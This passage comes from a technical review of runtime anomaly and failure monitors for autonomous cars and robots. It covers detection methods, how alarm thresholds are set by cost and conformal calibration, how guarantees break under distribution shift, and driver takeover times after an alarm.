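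Acharya and colleagues trained the model on ordinary photographs and tested it on 106,036 edited ones. Most showed an object pasted into the wrong setting, such as a bus indoors or an oven outdoors, and the rest showed an object enlarged to between two and five times its usual size. The AUROC was 0.980 when the model received the correct location and type of every object. It fell to 0.897 when the model had to identify the objects itself, and to 0.771 when it also had to find them. A car would have to find and identify the objects, so 0.771 is the relevant figure.

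The edited photographs may also have been too easy. Acharya and colleagues used an ordinary classifier's low confidence as the alarm, got an AUROC of 0.043, and concluded that confidence is unreliable for this purpose. But a score that far below 0.5 means that the classifier was nearly always *more* confident about the misplaced objects than about the others, perhaps because the pasted and enlarged objects were clearer or bigger. An alarm for high confidence would have scored 0.957 without using context. On another group's computer-generated indoor scenes, the graph model scored only 0.709 even when given the objects' correct locations and types, and 0.587 when it had to identify the objects itself.

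Acharya and colleagues did not test the model on driving, where it would need more information. Stop signs usually appear beside roads, so one printed on a roadside billboard would look normal unless the model also recognised the billboard.

### Scenes, interactions and behaviour

Traffic accidents often involve familiar objects in plausible places that are moving in the wrong way. In *An Expert Ensemble for Detecting Anomalous Scenes, Interactions, and Behaviors*, Ji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) trained separate models, or "experts", for different kinds of abnormal motion and combined them into a system called Xen.

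The scene expert predicts the next camera image and rebuilds the depth and movement in the scene. It is meant to detect when the car carrying the camera swerves, gets hit or comes too close to something. The interaction expert follows pairs of nearby road users and flags unusual relative movement, for example when two cars keep approaching each other without braking. The behaviour expert repeatedly predicts where each road user will be. A car's movement is regular if ten predictions made over the past second put it in almost the same place, but the car may be skidding if they put it in very different places.

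Xen rescales the experts' scores to make them comparable, then averages and smooths them with a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a changing quantity from noisy measurements. A slow collision between two distant cars barely changes the camera image, so the scene expert can easily miss it, but the interaction expert may still detect it.

Ji and colleagues tested Xen on 1,490 dashcam clips of real accidents and other anomalies from several continents. They trained it on the uneventful first parts of 3,275 other clips. The scene expert alone had an AUROC of 0.714. Adding the interaction expert raised this to 0.739, and adding the behaviour expert raised it to 0.751. The best earlier method in the comparison scored 0.684. Xen scored 0.779 on accidents that involved the camera car and 0.713 on accidents between other road users.

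These results are much lower than those in the simulator, partly because real traffic is so varied. Ji and colleagues also used a stricter test than many earlier studies, which rescaled the monitor's scores in each clip from 0 to 1 before measuring performance. Rescaling guarantees that some moment in every clip gets the highest possible score, which helps a great deal when every clip contains an accident. A monitor in a moving car can't do this, because it would need scores for moments that haven't happened yet.

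The dataset marks an anomaly as starting when it becomes inevitable, which is often before the impact. Everything earlier is labelled normal, so an alarm early enough to prevent the accident counts as a false alarm. Ji and colleagues used the same definition to choose which parts of the clips to train on, so Xen learned to treat as normal the last seconds in which a driver could still have avoided each accident. The results show that Xen can recognise an accident as it unfolds, perhaps with enough time to brake and reduce the damage, but they are weak evidence that it could call for caution beforehand.

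### Using a language model's idea of normal

A car may drive for years without passing a truck carrying traffic lights, but a person who sees one knows at once that the lights don't apply. Large language models have learned from enormous amounts of human writing, so they may have similar background knowledge without any training on driving data.

*Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) uses "semantic anomalies" to mean unusual combinations of familiar things that mislead a system as a whole. Its examples come from Tesla drivers, whose cars had reacted to traffic lights on a truck and braked for pictures of stop signs on billboards. In both cases the cars detected the objects correctly but should not have obeyed them.

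The monitor built by Elhafsi and colleagues checks the camera image twice a second. An object detector turns the image into short descriptions, such as a traffic light on a truck. A language model then goes through these descriptions and judges whether anything in them could confuse the car. The researchers tested the monitor in 69 simulated driving scenarios. Some contained ordinary stop signs and traffic lights, and others had printed stop signs, traffic lights being transported, or strange objects such as an elephant in the next lane. Without the monitor, the car stopped in unsafe places, including the middle of junctions and a motorway.

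Elhafsi and colleagues report that the language model recognised such anomalies effectively and that its explanations generally agreed with human judgment. It also complemented two conventional out-of-distribution detectors, because each method was good at different types of anomaly. It was less useful for a robot arm controlled by a neural network, which often failed for no reason a person could have guessed. The language model has no information about the inside of the system it monitors, so it can flag a scene that might confuse a sensible driver but cannot predict that a particular network will steer badly on wet cobblestones.

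The written descriptions are another weakness. If the detector's description mentions "a stop sign near the road" but leaves out the billboard, it contains nothing unusual for the language model to flag. A vision-language model processes images and text together, so it doesn't need these descriptions.

Writing out an explanation also takes time. A faster method is to compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a pretrained model uses to represent an image or a description. Similar scenes have similar embeddings, so the monitor can store those from uneventful drives and raise an alarm when a new one is far from all of them. Suppose similarity ranges from 0 to 1 and the alarm threshold is 0.8. A wet junction whose closest stored match scores 0.93 causes no alarm, while a truck full of traffic lights with a closest match of 0.61 does. However, this method brings back SelfOracle's main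 weakness, because a scene far from everything in the store may be perfectly safe, and the comparison alone doesn't show whether it is.

### Asking whether the action fits the scene

A printed stop sign is dangerous only if the car reacts to it. *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues, 2026) therefore judges the car's action together with the scene, and counts the scene as anomalous only if the car responds improperly.

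The monitor's vision-language model first receives 2.5 seconds of video ending before the decisive moment and chooses what a safe driver should do: continue, slow, stop or wait. It then receives a short description of how the car actually moved and uses fixed rules to compare that with its choice. If the chosen action is to continue or slow, the car may do either. If it is to stop, the car must stop or already be waiting. If it is to wait, the car must wait.

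In one test clip, a car on a highway approaches an overhead billboard with a red octagonal stop sign painted on it. The model outputs "continue", with the explanation that a real stop sign would never hang on a billboard above a free-flowing highway and that "since it is only an image, it commands no action." The car, however, slows from about 45 miles per hour to a stop. The monitor reports an anomaly because stopping is incompatible with continuing. If the car had driven on, the monitor would have raised no alarm. The rules are coarse, though. If the car had braked sharply to 20 miles per hour and then carried on, the monitor would have accepted this as slowing, even though the driver behind might have had trouble stopping in time.

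Adejumo and colleagues tested the monitor on 235 short videos, 110 of which showed the wrong action. They compared it with the same model judging each whole video in one step, without a separate description of the car's movement.

| | Two steps | One step |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 83.0% | 74.5% |
| Recall | 77.3% | 53.6% |
| False-positive rate | 12.0% | 7.2% |

The two-step monitor caught many more wrong actions but also raised more false alarms. Its mistakes are more worrying than the averages suggest. In a variant with similar overall results, where the researchers marked the decisive moment in each clip by hand, the monitor caught 65 of 70 needless reactions, such as braking for a picture. Failures to react to a real hazard, such as driving over a fire hose at the scene of a fire, are often more dangerous, and the monitor caught only 19 of 40.

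Another AI model generated all the videos, so the results may not carry over to real roads. Adejumo and colleagues also chose part of the instructions by testing more than 30 wordings on these same 235 videos, which probably raised the scores. One of their other experiments shows how easily such results can mislead. After further training, the model was 93.6% accurate on new clips of scenarios it had learned from, but about 73% accurate on groups of scenarios it had not learned from, which is worse than without the extra training.

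The monitor is also far too slow for use on the road. In the variant with hand-marked moments, the median delay was 46.9 seconds, and one clip in ten took more than 110 seconds. Much faster hardware or a smaller model might shorten the delay, but Adejumo and colleagues tested the monitor only on actions the car had already taken. To prevent a mistake, it would have to check the car's planned movement. For now, a more realistic use is to search recorded drives for mistakes and provide labels for a faster monitor. A person would still need to check many of those labels, especially where the car failed to react. General-purpose vision-language models also did poorly at recognising takeovers in BATON.

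### Unusual is not the same as dangerous

What counts as unusual depends on the training data. In *Learning Multi-Modal Self-Awareness Models for Autonomous Vehicles from Human Driving*, Ravanbakhsh, Baydoun and colleagues (2018) trained a monitor on uneventful patrols around a building. They use "self-awareness" to mean the ability to compare the present situation with past experience. One part of the monitor learned the vehicle's usual positions and speeds, and another learned the usual camera images and how they change.

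In one test, the vehicle met a pedestrian, made a U-turn and continued its patrol in the other direction. The anomaly score from the camera rose once the pedestrian was in full view and fell after the turn. The score based on position and speed stayed high because the vehicle had never driven the route in that direction, so this part of the monitor would have kept raising an alarm about a harmless change. The pedestrian was worth an alarm, but was unusual only because there were no pedestrians on the training patrols. If the developers had trained the monitor on a busy street, it would have scored a pedestrian as normal, even one about to step in front of the vehicle.

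Adding more varied data can therefore make the monitor worse at detecting danger, as in the earlier example of foggy training drives. Once an autoencoder has learned to rebuild rainy images, it will mostly stop raising alarms in rain, even if the car still steers badly in those conditions.

Le, Manhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Learning for Detection of Rare Driving Scenarios*, looked for unusual moments in 100 hours of real driving on European roads. They summarised each six-second window by features such as the change in speed, the weather, lane keeping and the risk of collision. They then used an isolation forest, which repeatedly splits the data at random until each window is alone. Unusual windows need fewer splits. The score is 2^(−h/c), where h is the window's average number of splits across the forest's trees and c is the number expected for typical data. With 256 windows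 per tree, c is about 10.2, so a window that needs ten splits scores about 0.51 and a window that needs four splits scores about 0.76. Their version first transforms the features using networks with random weights, which makes unusual combinations easier to separate.

Of the 100 highest-scoring windows, 84 matched rules that Le and colleagues had written to describe anomalies, compared with 12 of 100 random windows. This shows that the method finds windows the researchers would call anomalous, but the rules use the same features as the forest, and some cover events that are unusual but not necessarily dangerous. One rule matches a high risk of collision, while another matches heavy rain on a dry road, which may only mean that two sensors disagree. A rule about large relative changes in speed would also match many ordinary stops, because a car that brakes gently from 40 km/h to a standstill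 within six seconds gets the highest possible value.

The paper's discussion describes the 84 matches as 84% of the anomalies, but the figure is closer to precision than to recall. Elsewhere in the analysis, the rules matched 550 windows. If the same rules applied here, the top 100 contained only about 15% of the matching windows.

Two cases show how the designs differ. In the harmless case, a strikingly colourful car drives normally in front of the autonomous car. Ji and colleagues use this example to explain why their scene expert rebuilds depth and movement instead of colours. In the dangerous case, a faulty driving network steers the car off an ordinary sunny road, as in the tests by Grewal and colleagues. The percentages in the table are test results for these cases, and the other entries follow from how the designs work.

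| Design | Colourful car, driving normally | Faulty network on a sunny road |
|---|---|---|
| SelfOracle | May raise a false alarm, because it rebuilds colours | Caught 57% |
| Ensemble of driving networks | Silent if the paint doesn't affect the predicted steering | Caught 92–93% |
| Graph of objects | Silent if it still recognises a car | No alarm, because every object is in its usual place |
| Xen | Largely ignores the paint when rebuilding the scene, but may react when predicting the next image | May react once the car moves abnormally |
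| Comparison of action and scene | Silent if the car drives on normally | Should recognise the wrong action, but only after it has begun |

The designs that work best in both cases use what the car does or would do. Designs based only on the scene give just a guess at how the car will cope with it. None of the designs is well suited to the school street at drop-off time. The street looks the same every weekday, the driving networks may agree perfectly, and a car that continues at a steady 40 km/h breaks none of the action rules unless the vision-language model outputs that it should stop or wait.

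These monitors are therefore more useful alongside a monitor trained on failures than as a replacement for one. For the delivery robot, a person in a dinosaur costume would probably get a high anomaly score even though the robot can pass safely. A van reversing out of a driveway would get a low score because it happens every morning. The developers could use the scores to choose some of the video that experts mark, since unusual scenes are a good place to look for gaps in the written rule. They would still need the randomly chosen video, because a model of what is normal will rarely select video of the van.

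## Setting the alarm threshold

Lowering a monitor's alarm threshold catches more dangerous moments but causes more false alarms. Choosing the threshold is hard mainly because danger is rare.

### One dangerous window an hour

Suppose a monitor classifies driving in seven-second windows, and exactly one of the roughly 514 windows in an hour needs an alarm. At the BMW monitor's 20% false-positive rate, the other 513 windows produce about 103 false alarms, or one every 35 seconds. Its 85% recall yields an average of 0.85 correct alarms an hour, so about 0.8% of its alarms are justified (0.85/(0.85 + 102.6)).

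| False-positive rate | False alarms per hour | Share of alarms justified, at 85% recall |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 103 | 0.8% |
| 1% | 5.1 | 14% |
| 0.195% | 1 | 46% |

To give only one false alarm an hour, the monitor must raise no alarm in 512 of the 513 harmless windows. The last column is optimistic because raising the threshold also lowers recall. For example, SelfOracle's recall fell to 56% at Stocco and Calzana's stricter setting. At that recall, 10% of the alarms in the 1% row would be justified.

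In Wang and colleagues' tests, the BATON detection model caught 27% of takeovers at half a false alarm an hour, 28% at one and 30% at two. Lowering the alarm threshold enough to quadruple the false alarms therefore gained only about three percentage points, apparently because the model recognised some takeovers very clearly and could hardly distinguish the rest from ordinary driving.

The calculation assumes one dangerous window in every hour, which is far too many if danger means a likely collision. If only one hour in 100 contains such a window, the share of justified alarms in the bottom row falls from 46% to 0.8%.

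It also treats the windows as independent. This assumption affects the spacing of false alarms but not their average number. With independent windows and an average of one false alarm an hour, 37% of hours would have none. If false alarms come in runs of ten, perhaps because a shower lasts a little over a minute, about 90% of hours would have none and the others would have a long burst. Stocco and Calzana count consecutive false alarms as one, because the car would already be responding to the first.

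A false-positive rate is also hard to interpret without its unit. *SAFE* (2025), a failure monitor for robots, limits the share of successful runs in which an alarm sounds at any point. On hour-long trips, such a limit set at 5% would allow false alarms on one trip in 20, whereas a 5% rate per seven-second window would mean about 26 false alarms per trip.

### Weighing the two errors

One way to choose the threshold is to put a cost on each error. Let p be the probability that a window needs an alarm, C_false the cost of a needless alarm and C_miss the cost of a missed one. If a correct alarm prevents the harm and costs nothing itself, the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false with an alarm and p × C_miss without one. The monitor should raise the alarm when the first is smaller:

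(1 − p) × C_false < p × C_miss, which is the same as p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/101, or about 1%. The monitor should raise an alarm even in windows that are almost 99% likely to be harmless.

The same losses determine whether a monitor is worth having. In the example, the monitor with a 20% false-positive rate loses 103 units an hour to false alarms and 15 to misses, 118 in total. With the monitor off, the total is only 100. At a 1% rate and 56% recall, it is 5 + 44 = 49. If cutting false alarms to one an hour reduced recall to 28%, the total would be 1 + 72 = 73. The 1% setting therefore has the lowest total, even though the last setting produces fewer false alarms.

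The threshold should be higher when some alarms come too late to help. If alarms prevent the harm only half the time, the formula uses half of C_miss, and the threshold rises to 1/51, or about 2%.

The formula doesn't determine how many needless slowdowns are as bad as one collision. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) leaves this choice to the user of a camera-based object detector. The user sets λ, the number of false alarms worth accepting to avoid one missed object, and the detector keeps a possible object if its probability of being real is at least 1/(1 + λ). This is the same rule, with λ equal to C_miss/C_false.

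### Calibrating the probabilities

The cost rule works only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about one in 100 windows rated at 1% needs an alarm. A monitor trained on balanced clips, such as the BMW monitor, gives inflated scores, which developers can correct by adjusting the odds. On balanced clips, a calibrated score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. In the example, harmless windows outnumber dangerous ones by 513 to 1, so the odds become 9 to 513 and the probability is about 1.7%. The 1% threshold corresponds to an original score of about 0.84. A developer who applied 1% to the original scores would get an almost constant alarm.

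This correction doesn't help if the monitor's probabilities are wrong in particular conditions. On ordinary driving images, Taylor and colleagues' detector gave probabilities that were off by an average of 0.11 percentage points. But on foggy images from another collection, 17% of the possible objects with a stated probability near 9.1% were real. The cut-off for λ = 10 is 9.1%, so in fog the detector discarded objects it should have kept, as if the user would accept only about five false alarms to avoid a miss instead of ten.

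Low probabilities are also hard to check. A thousand windows correctly rated at 1% contain ten dangerous ones on average, but the count could easily be six or fourteen by chance.

### Guaranteeing a miss rate

Conformal calibration uses only the order of the scores, so it doesn't need calibrated probabilities. To limit misses to 5%, a developer could proceed as follows:

1. Collect 99 independent dangerous episodes that played no part in training.
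2. For each one, record the highest score the monitor gave while there was still time to respond.
3. Sort the 99 scores and use the fifth-lowest as the threshold, with an alarm whenever a score reaches it.

The next dangerous episode brings the total to 100. If it is the same kind of episode as the others, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The monitor misses it only if its score is among the five lowest, which has a probability of 5/100.

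With N episodes and a target miss rate of ε, the threshold is the kth-lowest score, where k is ε(N + 1) rounded down. With 19 episodes and a 5% target, the threshold is the lowest score. With fewer than 19, only a constant alarm can guarantee the target. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) gives 1/(N + 1) as the lowest miss rate that N examples can enforce.

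The episodes have to be separate events, because 99 frames from one near miss are nearly identical. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) therefore takes only one score from each recorded run, the score of the frame that is hardest to detect.

If the 99 episodes and the next dangerous one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 is equally likely, the probability of missing the next one is guaranteed to be at most 5%. This guarantee is an average over all the sets of 99 episodes the developer might have collected, so it may not hold for one particular set, as *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) points out. With 99 independent episodes, the threshold's true miss rate will be between about 2% and 9% nine times out of ten. A developer who wants 90% confidence that this particular threshold misses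 no more than 5% of dangerous episodes has to set it at the second-lowest score instead of the fifth-lowest, and accept more false alarms.

The guarantee also doesn't limit false alarms. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* with a simulated robot that picks up objects. Their monitor used a network's estimate of whether each grasp would succeed as its score. With a target miss rate of 5%, the monitor missed 5% of failed grasps and had a false-positive rate of 11%. Raising the target to 10% increased the miss rate to 10% and lowered the false-positive rate to 4%. When they replaced the score with random numbers, the miss rate stayed within its limit, but the false-positive rate rose to between 90% and 95%.

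They also used recorded drives to test a system that warns drivers when other road users come too close, with only 50 to 70 dangerous examples for calibration. The miss rate stayed within its limit, and on one of the two datasets the false-positive rate was well below 1%. But they shuffled the recordings before dividing them into calibration and test sets, which made the two sets alike. The test therefore confirms the mathematics but doesn't show how well the system would work in a new city.

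Luo and colleagues add that the guarantee is more useful to a single driver than to the owner of a large fleet, because a driver will rarely face more than one such danger. Across a fleet, an average miss rate of 5% could include a foggy morning when many cars miss hazards at once.

### When conditions change

Suppose the 99 episodes all come from summer. In winter, dirt on the camera lowers the scores in dangerous situations, and the monitor misses 20% of these situations because their scores fall below the threshold. The calibration data don't show this miss rate. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists other changes that undermine a conformal guarantee, including worn hardware, drifting sensors and changes in how operators behave.

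Calibrating in simulation carries the same risk. *Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification* (2026) tested networks that estimate a spacecraft's position and orientation from images, with conformal error margins meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. On new synthetic images, the margins contained it 88% to 91% of the time. The guarantee did not apply to real images because they were not exchangeable with the synthetic images used for calibration.

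*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such limits hold when robots attempt unfamiliar tasks. The robot arms were controlled by large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements, and the monitor reads the network's internal activity. With 90% confidence, the alarm threshold must limit false alarms to a set share of successful runs and flag at least a set share of failures before they happen. If no threshold passes the statistical tests, the method sets none.

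In 14 experiments on simulated tasks, the method returned no threshold in four to seven cases, depending on the targets, even though the limits were loose, allowing false alarms on 15% to 50% of successful runs. Where it did set a threshold, it met both the false-alarm limit and the detection target every time on new attempts at familiar tasks. On unfamiliar tasks, it met the false-alarm limit in 40% to 86% of cases and the detection target in 57% to 90%. A standard conformal threshold designed to limit only false alarms stayed within its limit in 57% to 71% of cases on familiar tasks and at most 21% on unfamiliar ones.

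The comparison favours the new method, because the new method's percentages leave out the experiments in which it set no threshold. The standard method also guarantees its limit only on average, so on familiar tasks it can exceed that limit in some experiments without breaking the guarantee. Its results on unfamiliar tasks are still poor. Podolinsky and colleagues could not certify useful targets on their real robot, because they had only 12 to 14 successful runs for calibration.

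They also calculate a minimum share of justified alarms, which ranges from 58% to 71% depending on the targets. These minimums are far higher than the 0.8% in the driving example, but about 58% of their runs were failures, so random alarms would also be justified about 58% of the time. If only one run in 514 failed, the same targets that guarantee 71% would guarantee less than 0.4%.

Developers can prepare for some changes by including them in the calibration data. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) added distracting objects and reworded the instructions, ran the robots again, and used the new runs for both training and calibration. On one real robot setup, this raised the average F1 across a range of thresholds from 0.41 to 0.54, but an alarm that always sounds would have scored 0.73. On another, F1 rose from 0.75 to 0.81, slightly above the 0.77 of a constant alarm.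 The added runs don't restore the guarantee, because nobody knows whether real changes will resemble them.

### Requiring persistence or a second opinion

Two simple ways to reduce false alarms are to wait until the score has stayed high for some time and to require two monitors to agree. The table shows both methods applied to the driving example, starting from a monitor with a 1% false-positive rate and 85% recall, and assuming that errors are independent and the danger lasts long enough to appear in two windows.

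| Rule | False alarms per hour | Recall | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor, one window | 5.1 | 85% | None |
| One monitor, two windows in a row | 0.05 | 72% | 7 s |
| Two monitors, both must agree | 0.05 | 72% | Until the slower one reacts |
| Two monitors, either is enough | 10 | 98% | None |

The real reductions are usually much smaller, because whatever causes a false alarm in one window, such as rain, is often still there in the next. If half of all false alarms continue into the next window, waiting for a second alarm in a row reduces them only from about 5 to 2.6 an hour.

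The delay is easier to accept with shorter windows. At ten frames a second, requiring five high scores in a row adds only 0.4 seconds. The delivery robot described earlier predicts events up to ten seconds ahead, and its operator needs six seconds to respond, so it can spend at most four seconds on confirmation. Even a short delay can make many alarms useless. At one false alarm an hour, the BATON detection model caught 28% of takeovers, but only 24% at least two seconds ahead and 12% three seconds ahead. (The test looked no further ahead than three seconds.)

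Two monitors help most if they make different mistakes. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) combines a monitor of the robot's observations with a monitor of its planned actions, and raises an alarm only when both scores are high. This gave far fewer false alarms while still catching 91% of failures. If each monitor has a conformal limit on false alarms, the combination stays within that limit because it can't raise an alarm unless both monitors do. However, it can miss more than either monitor alone, so two monitors that each miss up to 5% of dangerous episodes could together miss up to 10%.

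### Separate thresholds for separate contexts

A single threshold can meet its target on average but fall well short of it in some contexts. Taylor and colleagues tried to limit missed objects to 20%. One threshold for all weather missed 25% of objects in fog. Separate thresholds for fog, rain, snow and sand kept misses just below 20% in each, but produced 1.6 to 6.2 false detections per image. On another set of images, a threshold calibrated on clear days missed 28% to 36% of objects at night. Separate night thresholds met the target again, but produced 43 to 117 false detections per image.

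Setting a separate threshold for each context also divides the calibration data. If the 99 dangerous episodes come equally from five kinds of weather, each kind has about 20, and its threshold for a 5% miss rate is the lowest score among them. In a context with fewer than 19 episodes, the alarm is always on. The car must also recognise which context it is in, and the weather classifiers that Taylor and colleagues tried could not reliably identify fog.

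The cost rule needs separate thresholds only if the costs differ between contexts, because a calibrated probability of 1% means the same in fog as in sunshine. When Taylor and colleagues chose thresholds by cost, using a separate one for each kind of weather made almost no difference.

The threshold can also depend on the time since a task began. Failure scores tend to change during a task even when nothing is wrong, so a fixed threshold may be too strict at one stage and too loose at another. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) uses a threshold equal to the average score of successful runs at each moment, plus a margin. This limits false alarms over the whole run but gives no guarantee about missed failures, because the threshold is calibrated only on successful runs.

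### Graded alarms

A system can respond to a moderate risk by slowing down instead of stopping. Suppose a needless slowdown does 1 unit of harm, a needless stop does 10 and a missed danger does 100. Slowing down prevents half of the harm from a danger, and stopping prevents all of it. By the same reasoning as before, slowing is better than doing nothing once the risk exceeds about 2%, and stopping is better than slowing above about 15%. If stopping were the only response, the threshold would be about 9%. With both responses, the system reacts earlier but stops later, which could be too late if the risk rises quickly. It will also often slow down needlessly, and people may learn to ignore the slowdowns.

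A monitor can instead show a continuous level of risk. In *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025) designed one for test pilots that alerts them when the level passes a chosen threshold. They calibrated it on 50 simulated manoeuvres in which the aircraft exceeded a limit on sideways acceleration. In further simulations, the miss rate stayed within its target. But the monitor only had to give its alert a quarter of a second ahead, which leaves a pilot almost no time to react.

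A displayed level of 0.30 means that about 30% of the unsafe calibration runs looked less dangerous than the current situation does. It doesn't mean a 30% chance of exceeding the limit, so neither the pilot nor the cost rule should treat it as a probability of harm.

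## Responding to an alarm

An alarm makes a system safer only if it leads to a useful response in time. The response can be as mild as leaving a longer gap to the car ahead or as drastic as an emergency stop, and every response is dangerous in some situations.

### Six responses, from mildest to most disruptive

| Response | What happens | When it is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Wider safety margins | The car leaves a longer gap, brakes earlier or passes people at a greater distance | Moving away from a cyclist takes the car towards oncoming traffic |
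| Lower speed | The car slows down but carries on | Traffic behind is fast and close, or the car is joining a motorway |
| Fallback controller | A simpler controller drives | It depends on the sensor that failed, or takes over too late to recover |
| Remote operator | A person elsewhere gives advice or drives | The connection is down, the operators are busy, or the danger will arrive before the answer |
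| Person on board | The driver takes over | The driver is asleep or has too little time |
| Stop | The car halts, ideally off the road | It halts in a live lane, on a level crossing or in the path of an ambulance |

A car doesn't have to follow these in order, and it can combine them, for example by slowing down while it waits for an operator. The mild responses suit a monitor that raises many false alarms, because a needlessly long gap does little harm. They can also prevent collisions. According to Liu and colleagues, gaps of less than two seconds greatly increase the risk of a collision, and at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) a two-second gap is 60 metres.

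Stopping is often the safe default. In the Santa Monica collision described earlier, the car braked, struck the child and came to rest in its lane almost immediately, according to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. This was better than driving on to find a parking space. A remote agent later directed the car to the kerb.

A stationary car on a motorway is itself a hazard. If a driver approaching at 30 m/s notices it from 100 metres away and takes 1.5 seconds to react, 55 metres remain for braking. Hard braking on a dry road, at about 8 m/s², takes 56. Pulling over is safer, but the car has to find a clear shoulder and steer onto it, which may require the same perception that caused the alarm.

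### The time condition

A response can prevent harm only if

lead time ≥ decision time + response time + manoeuvre time.

The decision includes confirming the alarm and choosing what to do. The response time runs until the car or a person begins to act, and the manoeuvre is the braking or steering.

Lead time is normally calculated as if the vehicle will keep its current speed. A car travelling at 30 m/s that gets a warning seven seconds before it would reach a stationary lorry is therefore 210 metres away. Braking to a halt at 6 m/s² takes five seconds but only 75 metres, which the car would cover in 2.5 seconds at its original speed. Braking therefore uses 2.5 seconds of the lead time and leaves 4.5 for the decision and the response. In general, it uses v/(2a) seconds, where v is the speed and a the deceleration. On a slippery road that allows only 3 m/s², braking uses five seconds of the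 lead time and leaves two.

The table shows how hard the car must brake to stop before the lorry if the decision takes half a second. The average driver's 2.72 seconds comes from an analysis of 520 takeover cases cited in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review by Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025). The other response times are invented.

| Who responds | Response time | Braking needed if the car keeps its speed while waiting | Braking needed if it slows at 2 m/s² while waiting |
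|---|---|---|---|
| The car itself | None | 2.3 m/s² | No waiting |
| Average driver | 2.72 s | 4.0 m/s² | 2.5 m/s² |
| Slower driver | 5 s | 10 m/s² | 2.9 m/s² |
| Remote operator | 6 s | 30 m/s² | 3.2 m/s² |

If the car keeps its speed, neither the slower driver nor the remote operator can prevent the collision. The driver would have to brake at 10 m/s², which few cars can do, and the operator at 30 m/s², which no car on the road can do. If the car slows gently while they work out what is happening, both can stop it easily. A car that needs human help should therefore usually start slowing before anyone responds, if the traffic behind allows it.

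### How long people need

Researchers usually measure takeover time from the request to the driver's first deliberate input, such as turning the wheel by more than 2° or pressing the brake pedal by more than 10%. In a review of 100 articles, Liang and colleagues found that the average ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across studies. Within a study, most people respond fairly quickly and a few take much longer, so a system designed for the average driver would regularly give some drivers too little time.

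Takeovers that four manufacturers reported from real cars averaged only 1.14 seconds, probably because many of the drivers were testers already watching the road. Traffic also affects takeover time. In one simulator study in the review, young drivers with nothing else to do took over in 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic.

Many experiments give drivers seven seconds between the request and the point where the automation can no longer cope. Some researchers who tested this time budget think it is too short, and the recommendations in the review range from 5 to 15 seconds. Fifteen seconds is more than twice the longest warning Kuhn's monitor could give. At 30 m/s, a car covers 450 metres in that time, more than twice the distance in the example.

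Liang and colleagues subtract typical takeover times from the recommended budgets and get an average reserve of six seconds. They suggest that the best reserve may be two to three times the takeover time. This estimate depends heavily on which budgets the experimenters tried. In eight of the eleven studies that the review lists as examples, the recommended budget was the longest one tested or an even longer one, so experiments with longer budgets might have produced a larger reserve.

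More warning time isn't always better, though, because a driver who gets a request long before any danger is visible may take it for a false alarm and ignore it. The review therefore proposes predicting each driver's takeover time and adding a reserve, but it leaves open how large the reserve should be for different drivers and roads.

### Taking over well

A driver who has started to brake doesn't necessarily have the situation under control. In *When Context Dominates*, Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026) timed manoeuvres in a driving simulator from the driver's first input until the car had stopped before the hazard, changed lanes or got past it. The 38 participants received spoken requests to take over, either because a pedestrian had entered the road or because a crashed car was blocking a lane. Before each request, they had been holding a conversation, doing a memory task or doing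 nothing.

The manoeuvre took about 15 seconds with the pedestrian and about 6.5 seconds less with the crashed car, when the drivers' speed and braking were also steadier. Neither the conversation nor the memory task significantly changed the duration. Azimi and colleagues conclude that the type of hazard matters most, which supports giving people more time when the monitor's inputs include a pedestrian.

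The study doesn't show that distraction is harmless. Timing started only when the driver first acted, so the result leaves out any delay before that. Drivers also rated takeovers as less mentally demanding after the memory task than after no task, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted, so the task may not have burdened them as intended. And a long manoeuvre isn't necessarily a bad one, because the pedestrian stopped in the road and a careful driver might well have waited.

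Recordings from real roads show that danger can keep growing after a takeover. Wang and Zhou examined 2,031 cases in which a driver took over while closing in on the vehicle ahead. They calculated the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. In 78.5% of cases, it reached a lower minimum in the five seconds after the automation switched off than in the five seconds before. When the driver braked, the average time to collision reached its minimum about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off. A car closing at 5 m/s loses up to 6 metres of its gap in that time.

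This suggests that automatic emergency braking should stay ready for the first seconds of manual driving. It doesn't show that the takeovers made matters worse, because the gap was already shrinking and might have shrunk further without them. Wang and Zhou's model of human braking, described earlier, predicted the gap over five seconds with a typical error of 1.84 metres, even when it also had to predict the other vehicle's movement. A car could use such a model to check whether the driver's braking is likely to be enough.

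A car can't easily detect whether its driver is ready to take over. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) found that drivers with better situation awareness looked up and pressed the switch to manual mode sooner. But their first deliberate steering or braking depended mainly on how much mental capacity they had to spare. A camera that detects the driver looking up therefore doesn't show whether they are ready to steer or brake.

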